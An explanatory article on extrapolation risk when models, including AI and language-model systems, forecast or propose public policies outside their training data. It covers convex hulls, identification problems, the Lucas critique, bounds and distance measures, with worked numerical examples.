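# Extrapolation risk when AI-guided policies go beyond the training data

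## What it means for a proposed policy to lie outside the data

Extrapolation risk is the risk that a prediction about a public policy turns out wrong because the policy is unlike anything in the data behind the prediction. Governments depend on such predictions to estimate how much a new tax would raise, how many deaths a lower speed limit would prevent, or how many defendants would miss their hearings under a different bail rule. Analysts usually make them by fitting a model to past records, which means choosing a formula or a program and adjusting its numbers until its output matches what happened. They then enter the conditions that the proposal would create and read off the result. But the records only cover conditions that occurred, and the further a proposal departs from those conditions, the more the result depends on assumptions that analysts can't check against the records.

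A policy lever is a quantity that the decision-maker sets, such as a tax rate or a speed limit. A counterfactual is a question about what would happen under conditions that have not occurred. Any forecast for a measure not yet in force answers a counterfactual, and so does any claim about how last year would have gone under a different law.

The word "policy" has two meanings in this literature. For a government it is a measure that a public body could adopt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule by which the program picks an action in each situation. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, use it both ways: their "policy" is a language model, and the things it adjusts are monetary and fiscal "policy levers". From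 here on "policy" means only the public measure, and a rule that assigns an action to each case, such as release or detain, is a decision rule. (A bail rule is awkwardly both, since a legislature can adopt it as a policy and a judge then applies it case by case.)

### Questions near the data and questions far from it

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, a 2006 paper by the political scientists King and Zeng, illustrates the problem with US presidential approval. With a run of American data, one can reasonably ask how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. A model fitted to those data will also produce a figure for a rise of 200 points, by the same calculation. If the model subtracts one point of approval for each point of inflation, it predicts a fall of 200 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

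King and Zeng's other example is schooling. If a linear model estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also predicts that ten more years add $10,000 and fifty more add $50,000. The last figure is not credible, but the model produces it without any warning. King and Zeng are interested in the cases in between, where the question is not yet absurd but the answer already depends more on the assumption of linearity than on recorded incomes. Most real proposals that worry people are probably in that range.

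Why don't the data settle the matter? Aboutaleb, Danaf and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities*, give the reason. A learning algorithm typically picks the function f that minimises the average error over the n records it has:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the set of conditions in record i, yᵢ is the outcome, and ℓ measures how badly the prediction missed. Every term in the sum involves recorded conditions. Changing f in a region with no records leaves the sum unchanged, so the data do not constrain its shape there. That shape comes from the family of functions the analyst allowed. Their example is a proposed tax that would push a product's price above anything in the sales history. Even if a curve fits past sales best, the fit alone is no reason to trust it at the new price. An economist would rather rely on theory, in this case that people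 buy less as the price rises. A model whose form comes from theory, whether of physics or of economic behaviour, is a structural model.

The support of the training data is the set of conditions that occur with positive probability in the process that produced the records used to fit the model. New cases from within the support are out of sample, meaning that the training data contains many similar cases but not these ones. Cases from outside it are out of support. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a test as out of support when some set of conditions has positive probability in the test and zero probability in training. It distinguishes this from a milder situation, in which the test mixes familiar conditions in new proportions. This happens when a model fitted mostly on rural counties is applied mostly to urban ones, provided the training data included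 some urban counties.

Analysts commonly run an out-of-sample test, in which they hold back a random part of their records, fit the model on the rest and measure its error on the part held back. A model can have a low error on this test and still predict very badly out of support, because the held-back records come from the same region as the ones it learned from.

Interpolation is prediction between observed points, and extrapolation is prediction outside the region they cover. King and Zeng draw the boundary with the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the shape a rubber band would make around the points on a graph. They prefer the hull to the support because the support is very hard to estimate from a sample with more than a few variables. The hull is a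 rougher boundary because it can enclose empty space, and this is one reason they also use a measure of distance.

A what-if prediction can also be wrong close to the data, if the model treats a correlation as a cause. Aboutaleb and colleagues borrow an example about hotels, which charge more in peak season, so high prices and full rooms go together in the records. A model fitted to those records would predict that raising prices with a luxury tax fills hotels, even if the taxed price were well within the past range.

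### How a proposal leaves the data

The simplest way for a policy to lie outside the data is to set a policy variable beyond its past range, as recent US tariffs do. The effective tariff rate was roughly 2 percent in 2024 and about 13 percentage points higher by November 2025, according to Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures reported in the Free Press Journal's *'95% Of 2025 Tariff Costs Fall On US Consumers'*. CBO, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, described its structural tariff model in May 2026. The model relies on elasticities, which express how readily buyers switch between suppliers when relative prices change. The average elasticity for switching among foreign suppliers is 1.4 in the first year and 5 in the long run (CBO 2026). This type of model assumes that a given percentage change in relative prices always produces the same rate of switching, however large the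 tariff already is, but analysts can check that assumption only against tariffs that have existed. CBO acknowledges that the country has not changed tariffs on this scale in many decades, that little evidence exists on the long-term effects, and that buyers could turn out more or less responsive than the model assumes. Their response affects large budget estimates, such as CBO's November 2025 estimate that the year's tariff increases would cut deficits by $3 trillion through 2035.

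A proposal can also combine settings that nobody has used together, even though each is ordinary on its own. Imagine that some cities have tried a congestion charge and others a bus subsidy, but no city has tried both. An analyst models the change in traffic as

a × charge + b × subsidy + d × charge × subsidy

In every record either the charge or the subsidy is zero, so the last term is zero and d can take any value without changing the fit. The records therefore can't show whether the two measures strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) study this pattern in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, with applications such as predicting the effect of a drug combination from trials of single drugs. Assuming that separate effects simply add up makes prediction easy, but it amounts to assuming d is zero. Their method allows interactions and can recover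 them because it assumes a particular structure for how the factors combine and how random variation enters. Recovery is guaranteed only if that structure is right.

Setting both measures to a quarter of their past maximums would put the two-measure city inside the hull of the records but outside the support, because no city ever used both at once. Setting both to their maximums would put it outside the hull as well.

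King and Zeng ask what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 with everything else about it unchanged. This question lies outside the convex hull of the data because no autocracy had been close enough to Canada on the other measured characteristics. The same question about Poland in 1990 lies inside the hull because there had been autocracies that resembled Poland.

A policy can also lie outside the data when it applies a familiar measure to a new population. In *Policy4OOD*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that forecasts opioid overdose deaths in US states from each state's laws, economy and population. In one test, they trained it and nine comparison models on 40 states and used them to forecast deaths in nine others. Average error was higher than in the ordinary test for nine of the ten models. It rose by about 15 percent for their own model and more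 than doubled for one of the others, while for one it fell. The evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because their own model's error varied between training runs by more than that 15 percent, and the nine states may simply have been harder to forecast.

Whether a new population counts as out of support depends on which characteristics matter. A state whose unemployment and age profile fall within the range of the other 40 looks like an ordinary out-of-sample case on those variables. It may still differ in something nobody recorded, such as what local dealers sell.

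### Why a confidence interval can be too narrow

Analysts normally attach a confidence interval to a prediction: a range built so that, over many repetitions, it would contain the true value a stated share of the time, often 95 percent. One might hope that this takes care of the problem, since the interval does widen away from the data. For a straight line fitted to one variable, the standard error of the predicted average at a point x is

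s × √( 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

where s is the typical scatter around the line and x̄ is the average of the observed values. The second term under the root grows as x moves away from x̄. It grows for one reason only, which is that a small error in the slope matters more further out. Nothing in the formula allows for the possibility that the true relationship is not a line.

Made-up numbers for the schooling example show how large the error can be. Suppose one model is a straight line, with each extra year worth $1,000, and another is a curve on which x extra years are worth 1,040x − 40x² dollars. Between zero and one extra year the two never differ by more than $10, which no income survey would detect. At ten extra years the line gives $10,000 and the curve $6,400. At fifty the line gives a gain of $50,000 and the curve a loss of $48,000. If the data determine the line's slope to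 within $100 either way, the interval at ten years runs from $9,000 to $11,000. That is ten times as wide as at one year, but its lower end is still $2,600 above the curve's value.

King and Zeng point out that the interval is correct if the model is correct, but far from the data there is little reason to think the model is. They call the disagreement between the line and the curve model dependence, which is how much the answer changes between models that fit the observed data about equally well. They prove that how much such models can disagree grows with distance from the data. Searching for a better model does not help, because there are no observations in that region to test the candidates against. Better data, better theory or a different question can help.

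A more modest option is to state the assumption openly and report a range. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) makes an explicit assumption about the relationship's derivatives, meaning its slope or curvature, and uses it to derive upper and lower bounds for points outside the support. The bounds are only as reliable as that assumption, but readers can see it and dispute it.

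### How AI guides policy

In the most traditional arrangement, people draw up the options and a model predicts their effects. With CBO's tariff model, which does not use machine learning, a user enters a set of alternative tariff rates and gets estimates of imports and revenue. The opioid model of Ma and colleagues uses a neural network. An analyst swaps one set of laws for another in the input and compares the forecast deaths over the following six months. In this arrangement, a person decides how far to depart from past experience and has at least some chance of noticing when a proposal is strange.

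An algorithm can also search for the best option itself, usually by testing options on a learned simulator, a model fitted to data and used in place of the real system. Ma and colleagues use their forecasting model this way. They add Monte Carlo tree search, which builds plans step by step and devotes more of its trials to plans that score well. The number of possible plans grows fast with the number of decision periods. Ten candidate measures plus the option of doing nothing allow 14,641 sequences over four periods. The search scores plans by predicted deaths, and the stated objective has no penalty for departing from past state policies, so the search rather than the analyst determines how far a plan goes beyond them.

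In the newest arrangement, a language model proposes or assesses measures. The US Department of Transportation plans to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini, according to ProPublica reporting carried in Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026). One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues "We want good enough". *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Estonia's prime minister has suggested that parliament check bills with AI. The suggestion followed the discovery, by an AI tool that a member of the public built, of errors in draft legislation that had let online casinos avoid tax, costing about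 €2 million a month.

Researchers have let language models choose a policy's numbers as well as draft its rules. In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) had a language model set income-tax rates for 50 simulated households over 120 months. By the end, the model's rates scored higher than the US federal system and a standard formula from economic theory on a measure that multiplies equality by average wealth. The households were also language models, so the result shows how programs responded to tax rates set by another program. Dubey and colleagues add a safeguard to a similar design. Each simulator limits how far the language model may change a policy setting, and proposals beyond those limits incur a penalty.

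Distance from the data is harder to define for a language model than for a forecasting model. A forecasting model is fitted to a table of past conditions and outcomes, so an analyst can check whether a proposed tax rate falls within the table's range. A language model learns mostly from text, which may discuss tax rates that no country has ever levied alongside rates that many have. When it suggests a figure, an analyst often has no particular set of records to compare it with. This adds to the worry, reported by Newhouse (2026) in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

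## Mathematical arguments that confidence should fall with distance

King and Zeng prove in a few lines of algebra that models can disagree more as a question moves away from the data. The proof covers almost any pair of models and any kind of outcome.

Let g₁ and g₂ be two models that each predict an outcome from a set of conditions x, and let X* be a point in the middle of the data, such as the average of the records. The proof assumes that both models fit about equally well at X*, so that g₁(X*) and g₂(X*) are nearly the same. It also assumes a Lipschitz condition, which means that the prediction of g₁ changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and that of g₂ by at most L₂. These limits must hold over a convex region that contains both the data and the proposal.

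Adding and subtracting the two predictions at X* splits the gap between the models at x into three parts:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(X*)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(X*)] + [g₁(X*) − g₂(X*)]

The first bracket is the change in g₁ between X* and x, which is at most L₁ times the distance between those points. The second is the same change for g₂, at most L₂ times the distance. The last bracket is close to zero by assumption. Since the size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes, it follows that, apart from any small gap at X*,

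|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from X* to x)

This result is an upper bound on how much two models can disagree. Two models that agree at X* and have the same slope everywhere will agree at any distance, and they may both be wrong. So the bound doesn't predict either model's error, or even the usual size of the gap between them. King and Zeng go a little beyond their algebra when they conclude that inferences far from the data are "more likely" to be model dependent. That is a reasonable guess about the models people use, but the proof shows only that the maximum possible disagreement grows with distance.

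King and Zeng call the steepness condition weak because most models in social science journals meet it. But it rules out sudden jumps, which policies sometimes cause. For example, a waste levy might reach a level at which trucking rubbish across the border becomes cheaper than paying it. An analyst can add such a jump to a model as a separate variable, but only after working out that it exists and roughly where it is.

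### A levy tried only between 0 and 10

Suppose that cities have charged landfill levies of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 euros a tonne, and that an index of landfill waste stands at 100 where there is no levy. Model A is a straight line, 100 − 2x, where x is the levy. Model B adds a slight curve:

100 − 2x + 0.01(x − 5)²

Within the data, the two never differ by more than 0.25. The table compares their predictions at the edge of the data and beyond it. The ceiling comes from King and Zeng, and the last column gives half the width of the 95 percent confidence interval around a fitted straight line.

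| Levy | Model A | Model B | Gap | Ceiling on the gap | Interval, plus or minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80.25 | 0.25 | 20.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 62.25 | 2.25 | 61.5 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 184.5 | 4.9 |

The ceiling uses a levy of 5 as X*, where both models predict exactly 90. Model A's slope has a magnitude of 2 everywhere. Model B is steepest at a levy of zero, where its slope has a magnitude of 2.1. The ceiling at a levy of 50 is therefore (2 + 2.1) × 45 = 184.5, about nine times the actual gap, because it allows for one model rising as steeply as it can while the other falls as steeply as it can.

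The actual gap between the two models at a levy of 50 euros is still large enough to matter. Model A predicts that landfill would end altogether, while model B predicts that about a fifth of the waste would remain.

The interval in the last column comes from the standard-error formula for a straight line given earlier. A fitted line passes through the average point of the data, so its height at x is the average outcome plus the slope times (x − x̄). The average outcome has variance s²/n, and the slope term has variance (x − x̄)²s²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². Under the usual assumptions, the errors in the two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the standard error is the square root of the sum.

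With one record at each levy, n is 11, x̄ is 5 and the sum of squares is 110. If the residual standard deviation (the typical scatter around the line) is 0.5, the standard error at a levy of 50 is 0.5 × √(1/11 + 2025/110), or about 2.15. The multiplier for a 95 percent interval with this few records is 2.26, which gives a margin of ±4.9. An analyst whose fitted line matched model A would report that the index at a levy of 50 will be between −4.9 and 4.9. If model B is correct, the true index at that levy is more than 15 points outside the interval. Model B's predictions first fall outside the 95 percent interval at a levy of about 16.

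An ordinary test on these 11 records would usually miss the curve, because the curvature coefficient is only 0.01 and its standard error is about 0.017. If the analyst keeps the curved term anyway, as a precaution, the 95 percent interval at 50 grows from ±4.9 to about ±79, and even that assumes the curve is quadratic. The same records therefore support either a precise forecast or almost none, depending on whether the analyst allows for a curve that the data can't confirm or exclude.

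### Why more data of the same kind doesn't settle it

Enough records would make it possible to tell model A from model B. With 100 records at each levy, the standard error on the curvature falls to 0.0017, and a coefficient of 0.01 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

Model C matches model A up to a levy of 10, then stays at 80 at every higher levy. This is plausible because a levy of 10 may be enough to make people sort everything that is easy to sort, and there may be no other way to dispose of the rest. Models A and C differ by 80 points at a levy of 50, but no number of records between 0 and 10 can distinguish them.

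Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, starts a general argument from the distinction between statistical problems and identification problems. A statistical problem comes from having too few records and shrinks as they accumulate, while an identification problem would remain even with an unlimited sample. Manski, an economist, thinks that identification is the core difficulty of social science, and that it explains why researchers with the same data can disagree for decades about welfare or job training without any of them making a logical mistake.

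Extrapolation is Manski's first example. An unlimited sample would reveal only the joint distribution of conditions and outcomes, meaning how often each combination occurs. If no city ever charges a levy near 50, that distribution would be the same whatever effect a levy of 50 would have. Every answer at 50 is therefore compatible with the data, and choosing between them requires an assumption.

To extrapolate beyond the observed levies, an analyst needs what Manski calls a global restriction, an assumption about the relationship over its whole length, such as that it is a straight line. Assuming only that the outcome changes continuously with the levy isn't enough. Continuity means that outcomes are close together when levies are close enough together, but it doesn't fix how close is close enough, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether 50 is near 10. A statistical test can detect the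 failure of a global restriction inside the support, but Manski points out that a failure outside it is "inherently not detectable" from the data at hand.

*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (Yao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same division in a very different field. It proves a theorem about when a scientific emulator, a learned simulator of a physical system such as the atmosphere, can answer a what-if question. The core of the argument was checked by computer. The paper then distinguishes three cases by where the target of the question lies, and the levy can illustrate all three.

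When the target value occurs with positive probability, the data determine the answer, whatever the shape of the relationship. For example, some cities have charged a levy of exactly 7, so an analyst can average their outcomes without fitting a curve.

A target can also lie in the support and yet have probability zero. If cities could set any levy between 0 and 10, the chance of finding one at exactly 7.35 would be zero, but there would be levies arbitrarily close to it. Assuming only that the expected outcome changes continuously with the levy, the analyst can estimate it at 7.35 by averaging the records in a window around that value and narrowing the window as more records come in. Manski adds that if the window narrows too fast, it will contain too few records. With N records and one variable, it has to shrink more slowly than 1/N, and with three variables, more slowly than 1/N^(1/3).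 Models with many variables therefore need far more data, even for questions that the data can answer in principle.

A levy of 50 lies outside the support of the data, so the answer comes entirely from the class of models the analyst was willing to consider, or from knowledge of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues state that the observed data alone cannot verify this kind of assumption.

The division between inside and outside the support is sometimes too strict to be useful. In the original example, cities charge only whole euros, so a levy of 4.50 is technically outside the support, but this is little cause for concern. With the slope limits used earlier, two models that agree at 4 can differ by at most 2.05 at 4.50, compared with 184.5 at 50. Distance gives some idea of how far the models could disagree, which a yes-or-no test of support does not.

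Manski also describes a way to leave the support that is harder to notice. Suppose every city sets its levy by a formula based on its population. The records then contain no large city with a small city's levy, so they can't show the effect of changing the levy while population stays the same, even though both variables vary widely. Yao and colleagues face this problem with climate records, in which carbon dioxide and sea-surface temperature have risen together. An emulator can predict past weather well while treating effects of the warmer sea as effects of carbon dioxide.

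Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, connects extrapolation to what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of acting on a conclusion that may be wrong. This problem matters greatly for predictions of important social outcomes.

### Ranges that widen as the policy changes

An analyst who doesn't want to assume a straight line can, as mentioned earlier, assume something weaker and report a range.

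*Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) applies this idea to a method that compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the exam mark that earns a scholarship. This gives the scholarship's effect at the cutoff. To estimate the effect for students with higher marks, one can compare them with students who have the same marks but no scholarship because their group has a higher cutoff. If the two groups' outcomes without a scholarship differed by the same amount at every mark, subtracting that difference would give the exact effect.

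The weaker assumption is that the difference changes by at most B for each mark. The true effect at a distance d from the cutoff then lies within B × d of the exact answer, though somebody has to choose B. If B is 0.2, the range is ±1 at five marks and ±4 at twenty. The range is sharp, meaning that every value in it is compatible with the data and the assumption, so only a further assumption can narrow it. It resembles King and Zeng's ceiling, but it concerns the true effect rather than the gap between two models.

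Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2018), in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, derive ranges for the effects of policies that change how many people take something up. They illustrate the method with invented data in which three levels of encouragement, such as subsidies of different sizes, produce take-up of 35, 60 and 70 percent. If people are ranked from most to least keen, the data give the average effect for those between the 35 and 70 percent marks, because raising the subsidy brings them in.

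A subsidy generous enough to raise take-up to 90 percent would add 55 percent of the population to those treated at the lowest subsidy. The data cover 35 of those 55 percentage points. The other 20 points are people who declined the treatment at every subsidy on record, so there is no evidence on how they fare with it.

The outcome in the example is a yes-or-no event, and the true average effect of the treatment on its probability is 0.046 among everyone the new subsidy brings in. Without any assumption about how the effect varies along the line, the data only show that this average lies between −0.138 and 0.407. Assuming that the probability of the event falls steadily from the keenest people to the least keen, both with and without the treatment, narrows the range to between −0.095 and 0.077. Also assuming that both probability curves are smooth, specifically ninth-degree polynomials, narrows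 it to between 0 and 0.067.

Mogstad and colleagues then keep that last set of assumptions and vary the policy. The range is a single number when take-up is 60 or 70 percent, because those policies are in the data, and it is very narrow in between. Above 70 percent, the range widens as the new policy draws in more people. This is probably the clearest demonstration that uncertainty should grow with distance, because only the policy changes.

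*Identification and Extrapolation with Instrumental Variables* (Mogstad and Torgovitsky, 2017), a review, shows more clearly how much the assumptions matter, using a similar example about mosquito nets. The take-up rates come from an experiment in Kenya that varied the price of nets, and the malaria infections are simulated. The review bounds the effect of a net on the chance of infection among people who buy one. If the curves are fourth-degree polynomials, the effect lies between −0.494 and −0.073, so nets protect their buyers. With ninth-degree polynomials the range is −0.537 to 0.049, and with no limit on the shape it is −0.587 to 0.154. Whether the same information from the data determines the sign of the effect therefore depends on how much the analyst lets the curves bend.

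Analysts often extrapolate by choosing the most flexible curve that their data can determine exactly. Mogstad and Torgovitsky call this backward. They argue that an assumption needs its own justification, and that if the data then can't produce a single number, the analyst should report the range of possible values.

### People respond to the new rules

These ranges depend on Mogstad and colleagues' assumption that a new policy changes who takes the treatment but not what the treatment does for each person. That assumption could easily fail for mosquito nets. If nearly everyone sleeps under a net, there may be less malaria to catch, so a net would make less difference to its owner.

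The economist Robert Lucas raised a general version of this worry in 1976, in a paper called *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. The coefficients of a fitted model summarise how people behaved under the old rules. But people decide what to do partly by looking ahead to what the government will do. When the rules change, their expectations change, and so does the behaviour behind the coefficients. In symbols, an analyst fits

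outcome = g(x, θ)

and treats θ, the list of coefficients, as a constant. Lucas argued that θ itself depends on the policy in force, so a value estimated under one policy may not apply under another.

The levy shows why this differs from the argument about distance. Suppose past levies came and went with each city budget, and firms expected any levy to last a year. A sorting machine costs 30 euros for each tonne of waste it can divert annually. A levy of 10 that lasts one year saves only 10 of those euros, so no firm buys the machine. If parliament then makes a levy of 10 permanent, the machine pays for itself in three years and firms buy it. Waste then falls much further than model A or model B predicts, even though the data already included a levy of 10.

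Applying the permanent levy still seems to be extrapolation, along a variable that nobody measured. No record contains a levy that firms expected to be permanent, so the new policy lies outside the support once expected duration counts as one of the conditions. But a measure of distance can only use the variables in the records, and on those variables the permanent levy looks ordinary. Checking the distance therefore protects against unusual values of the policy lever, but not against a familiar value that people have new reasons to respond to.

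Machine learning is exposed to the same problem. Aboutaleb and colleagues point out that standard learning methods assume a fixed process behind the data, and that a policy intervention can change that process. The joint distribution of past conditions and outcomes doesn't show how it will change, so someone has to state which relationships stay the same. Dominitz and Manski (2024) want to replace the usual tests on held-back records with an evaluation across all the populations a predictor might face, including ones that differ from the population that produced the training data. Developers would then have to confront the possibility that the future won't resemble the past, and specify which futures are possible, because that can't be determined from the records.

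### When theory can justify extrapolation

Extrapolation can still work. Engineers landed probes on the Moon before anyone had been there, using laws of motion that earlier scientists had tested on falling bodies and the orbits of planets. If a theory is good enough, a lack of data at the exact point of interest hardly matters. This is the strongest objection to treating distance as a reason for doubt, and nobody in this literature really denies it. Aboutaleb and colleagues quote the economist Hal Varian's remark that "naive empiricism can only predict what has happened in the past," and they say the main function of theory is to justify the global assumptions that extrapolation needs.

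The disagreement is over how much a given theory implies. Economic theory gives good reason to expect landfill waste to fall as the levy rises. Suppose the data show that the index is 80 at a levy of 10. Since waste can't be negative, the index at a levy of 50 must be between 0 and 80. If we also assume that each extra euro has no more effect than the one before, the index at a levy of 20 must be between 60 and 80. That is a useful range, but the range at 50 is still 0 to 80. Models A, B and C satisfy both assumptions all the way to 50, so we can't use these assumptions to choose between them.

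To get model A's single figure of 0, an analyst has to assume a straight line. The theory that people respond to prices supports a downward slope but doesn't imply that the line is straight. Aboutaleb and colleagues pass over this a little quickly in their example of the taxed product, where the economist extrapolates along a straight line. Far from the data, the prediction depends mostly on this extra assumption. The same is true of the fixed elasticities in CBO's tariff model.

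Mogstad and Torgovitsky apply a similar test to other common assumptions. They find economic arguments for some, but think others, such as the assumption that unobserved differences between people follow a normal distribution, are nearly always made for convenience.

Knowing part of the mechanism can also help. Yao and colleagues' method takes the direct effect of carbon dioxide on the atmosphere from physics and leaves the emulator to learn everything that follows. They first tested it on a simple system whose exact equations are known, a substance drifting and spreading through a fluid. Drift speed and spreading rate were almost perfectly correlated in the training data, and the test varied them separately. Supplying the known mechanism reduced the error in the predicted response by up to 89.6 percent. In climate emulators, where the supplied physics covered only part of the mechanism,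 it reduced the error under severe shifts in carbon dioxide by 18.2 to 31.8 percent, a worthwhile gain that still left more than two-thirds of the error.

The guarantee has three requirements. The direct effect of carbon dioxide must be the same whatever the other conditions are. Carbon dioxide must vary independently of the other disturbances acting on the system. Finally, the responses within the observed range must determine the response at the target. For a target outside the support, this last requirement is again the extrapolation assumption. Theory has made that assumption narrower and easier to examine, but anyone relying on the guarantee still has to justify it.

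The equivalent conditions are harder to meet for a public policy. The theory's equations have to keep their form beyond the range where anyone has tested them, and mechanisms that were negligible in the past, such as illegal dumping, have to stay negligible at the new setting. Lucas's point is that the numbers in the equations also have to stay the same when the policy changes, whereas a space agency's plans have no effect on the laws of motion. Economists who build structural models try to meet this condition by estimating people's preferences and firms' technology instead of their past behaviour, assuming that a tax changes what people do but not what they want. That assumption is often plausible, though less so over decades, when a policy may change tastes too.

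When two theories both fit the past, Manski sees only two ways to choose between them. We can judge which is more plausible, though people will disagree about that, or collect new data at a point where the theories' predictions differ. Testing the levy this way doesn't require going straight to 50. At a levy of 20, model C predicts an index of 80, while A and B predict 60 and 62.25. With scatter of only 0.5, a trial in one city would show whether C is wrong, and trials in a few more would distinguish A from B.

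## How distance from the data is measured

When a proposal involves only one policy lever, its distance from the data is easy to calculate. If past landfill levies never exceeded 10 euros, a levy of 50 euros is 40 euros above the past maximum. Most real proposals differ from past cases in several ways at once, so analysts have to combine the differences into a single result. They have several methods for doing this, and two methods can give opposite results for the same proposal.

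Every method needs a full description of the proposal, with a value for each lever and every other condition in the model. Analysts often produce one by taking a real record and changing a single variable. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, warn that the result may be an artificial case in a region where training data are sparse and models are unreliable. In an example using Boston housing data, they raise the number of rooms in one record from 6.54 to 7.54 and leave the crime rate, the tax rate and all other variables unchanged. Distance measures are used to check whether any real neighbourhood resembles the altered record.

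### Ranges and correlations

The simplest test is a range check, which compares each variable with its lowest and highest recorded values. It is quick and easy to explain, but it checks the variables one at a time. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60, among whom the Hispanic patients were all between 30 and 40. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient would pass the range check on both age and ethnicity, even though the training data include no similar patients.

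The same thing happens with policy levers that have moved together. Suppose several hundred cities each have a congestion charge and a parking fee, and cities with a high charge nearly always have a high fee. An analyst standardises each lever by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above average. The two levers have a correlation of 0.9, and each ranges from about −3 to 3.

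One proposal sets the charge at 1.5 and the fee at −1.5, and another sets both at 1.5. Both proposals pass the range check easily, and each is a straight-line distance of 2.12 from the average city.

Mahalanobis distance separates them. It measures distance from the centre of the data, scaled by how much the variables vary and move together:

D = √[ (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄) ]

Here x is the proposal, x̄ is the average record, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two standardised levers a and b with correlation r, the formula reduces to

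D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

For the proposal (1.5, −1.5), D² is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45, so D is 6.7. For (1.5, 1.5), D² is (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 2.37, so D is 1.5.

The difference arises because cities rarely set the charge and the fee far apart. The gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the first proposal's gap of 3 equals 6.7 standard deviations. If the records follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about 31 percent of cities are further from the centre than the second proposal, and about one in six billion would be further out than the first.

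An ordinary confidence interval already takes this distance into account. In a linear regression on n records, the standard error of the predicted average is

s × √( 1/n + D²/(n − 1) )

This formula extends the earlier one for a straight line to several variables. With 300 cities, the standard error for the first proposal is 3.7 times that for the second. As with the levy, the interval is reliable only as far as the model is accurate, and this model assumes that the effects of the charge and the fee are linear and add together.

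Mahalanobis distance works best when the records form a single oval cloud. If half the cities set both levers low and the other half set both high, the empty centre has a distance of zero. The matrix S is also hard to estimate with many variables, and with more variables than records it has no inverse, so the formula can't be used.

The distance is also hard to interpret. The average of D² over the records is almost exactly the number of variables, so a distance of 3.2 is extreme with one variable and ordinary with ten. Few decision-makers would know what a distance of 6.7 means, and central banks have tried translating such distances into the bias of a coin.

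### Testing membership of the convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the records. It takes combinations of values into account without assuming that the records form an oval cloud. With several hundred normally distributed records, the proposal that raises both levers would almost certainly fall inside the hull, and the one that raises one lever and lowers the other would almost certainly fall outside.

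For a long time hardly anyone used the hull with more than a few variables, because building it takes too much computation. The number of faces can grow as n^(k/2) for n records and k variables. With 1,000 records and ten variables, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ faces. King and Zeng avoided the problem by testing whether a point is inside the hull without building the hull.

Their test relies on the fact that a point is inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the records. So the computer looks for weights g₁, …, gₙ that satisfy

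Σ gᵢxᵢ = x, Σ gᵢ = 1, and every gᵢ ≥ 0

This is a linear programming problem. Linear programming usually finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear conditions, but here it only has to find out whether any solution exists. Existing software does this in seconds, even with very many variables. King and Zeng later learned that the mathematician Kallay had published a related method in 1986, which almost nobody had noticed.

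In the earlier example of cities that have tried a congestion charge or a bus subsidy but never both, suppose the records are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The proposal (1, 1) is inside the hull because it equals half of the first record plus a quarter of each of the others. The proposal (3, 3) would need a weight of 0.75 on each of the second and third records. Those weights add up to 1.5, but the weights must sum to 1, so the proposal is outside the hull.

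A serious weakness of the test is that the proposal (1, 1) passes even though it lies in an empty part of the hull. A single unusual record can also change the result. In the parking example, one odd city at (2, −2) would bring the mixed proposal (1.5, −1.5) inside the hull, since that proposal lies three-quarters of the way from a record at (0, 0) to the odd city. King and Zeng assume that analysts have already removed such outliers. The test also gives only a yes or no, so a proposal just outside the hull gets the same result as one far away.

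### Counting the records nearby

To deal with the empty spaces, King and Zeng also count how many records are close to the proposal. They use a version of Gower distance, which is the average difference between two cases, with each variable's difference expressed as a share of its range:

G = (1/K) Σ |xₖ − yₖ| / rₖ

K is the number of variables and rₖ is the range of variable k in the data. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ, on average, by 30 percent of each variable's range. The formula also accepts yes-or-no variables, coded as 0 and 1, which are less suited to Mahalanobis distance.

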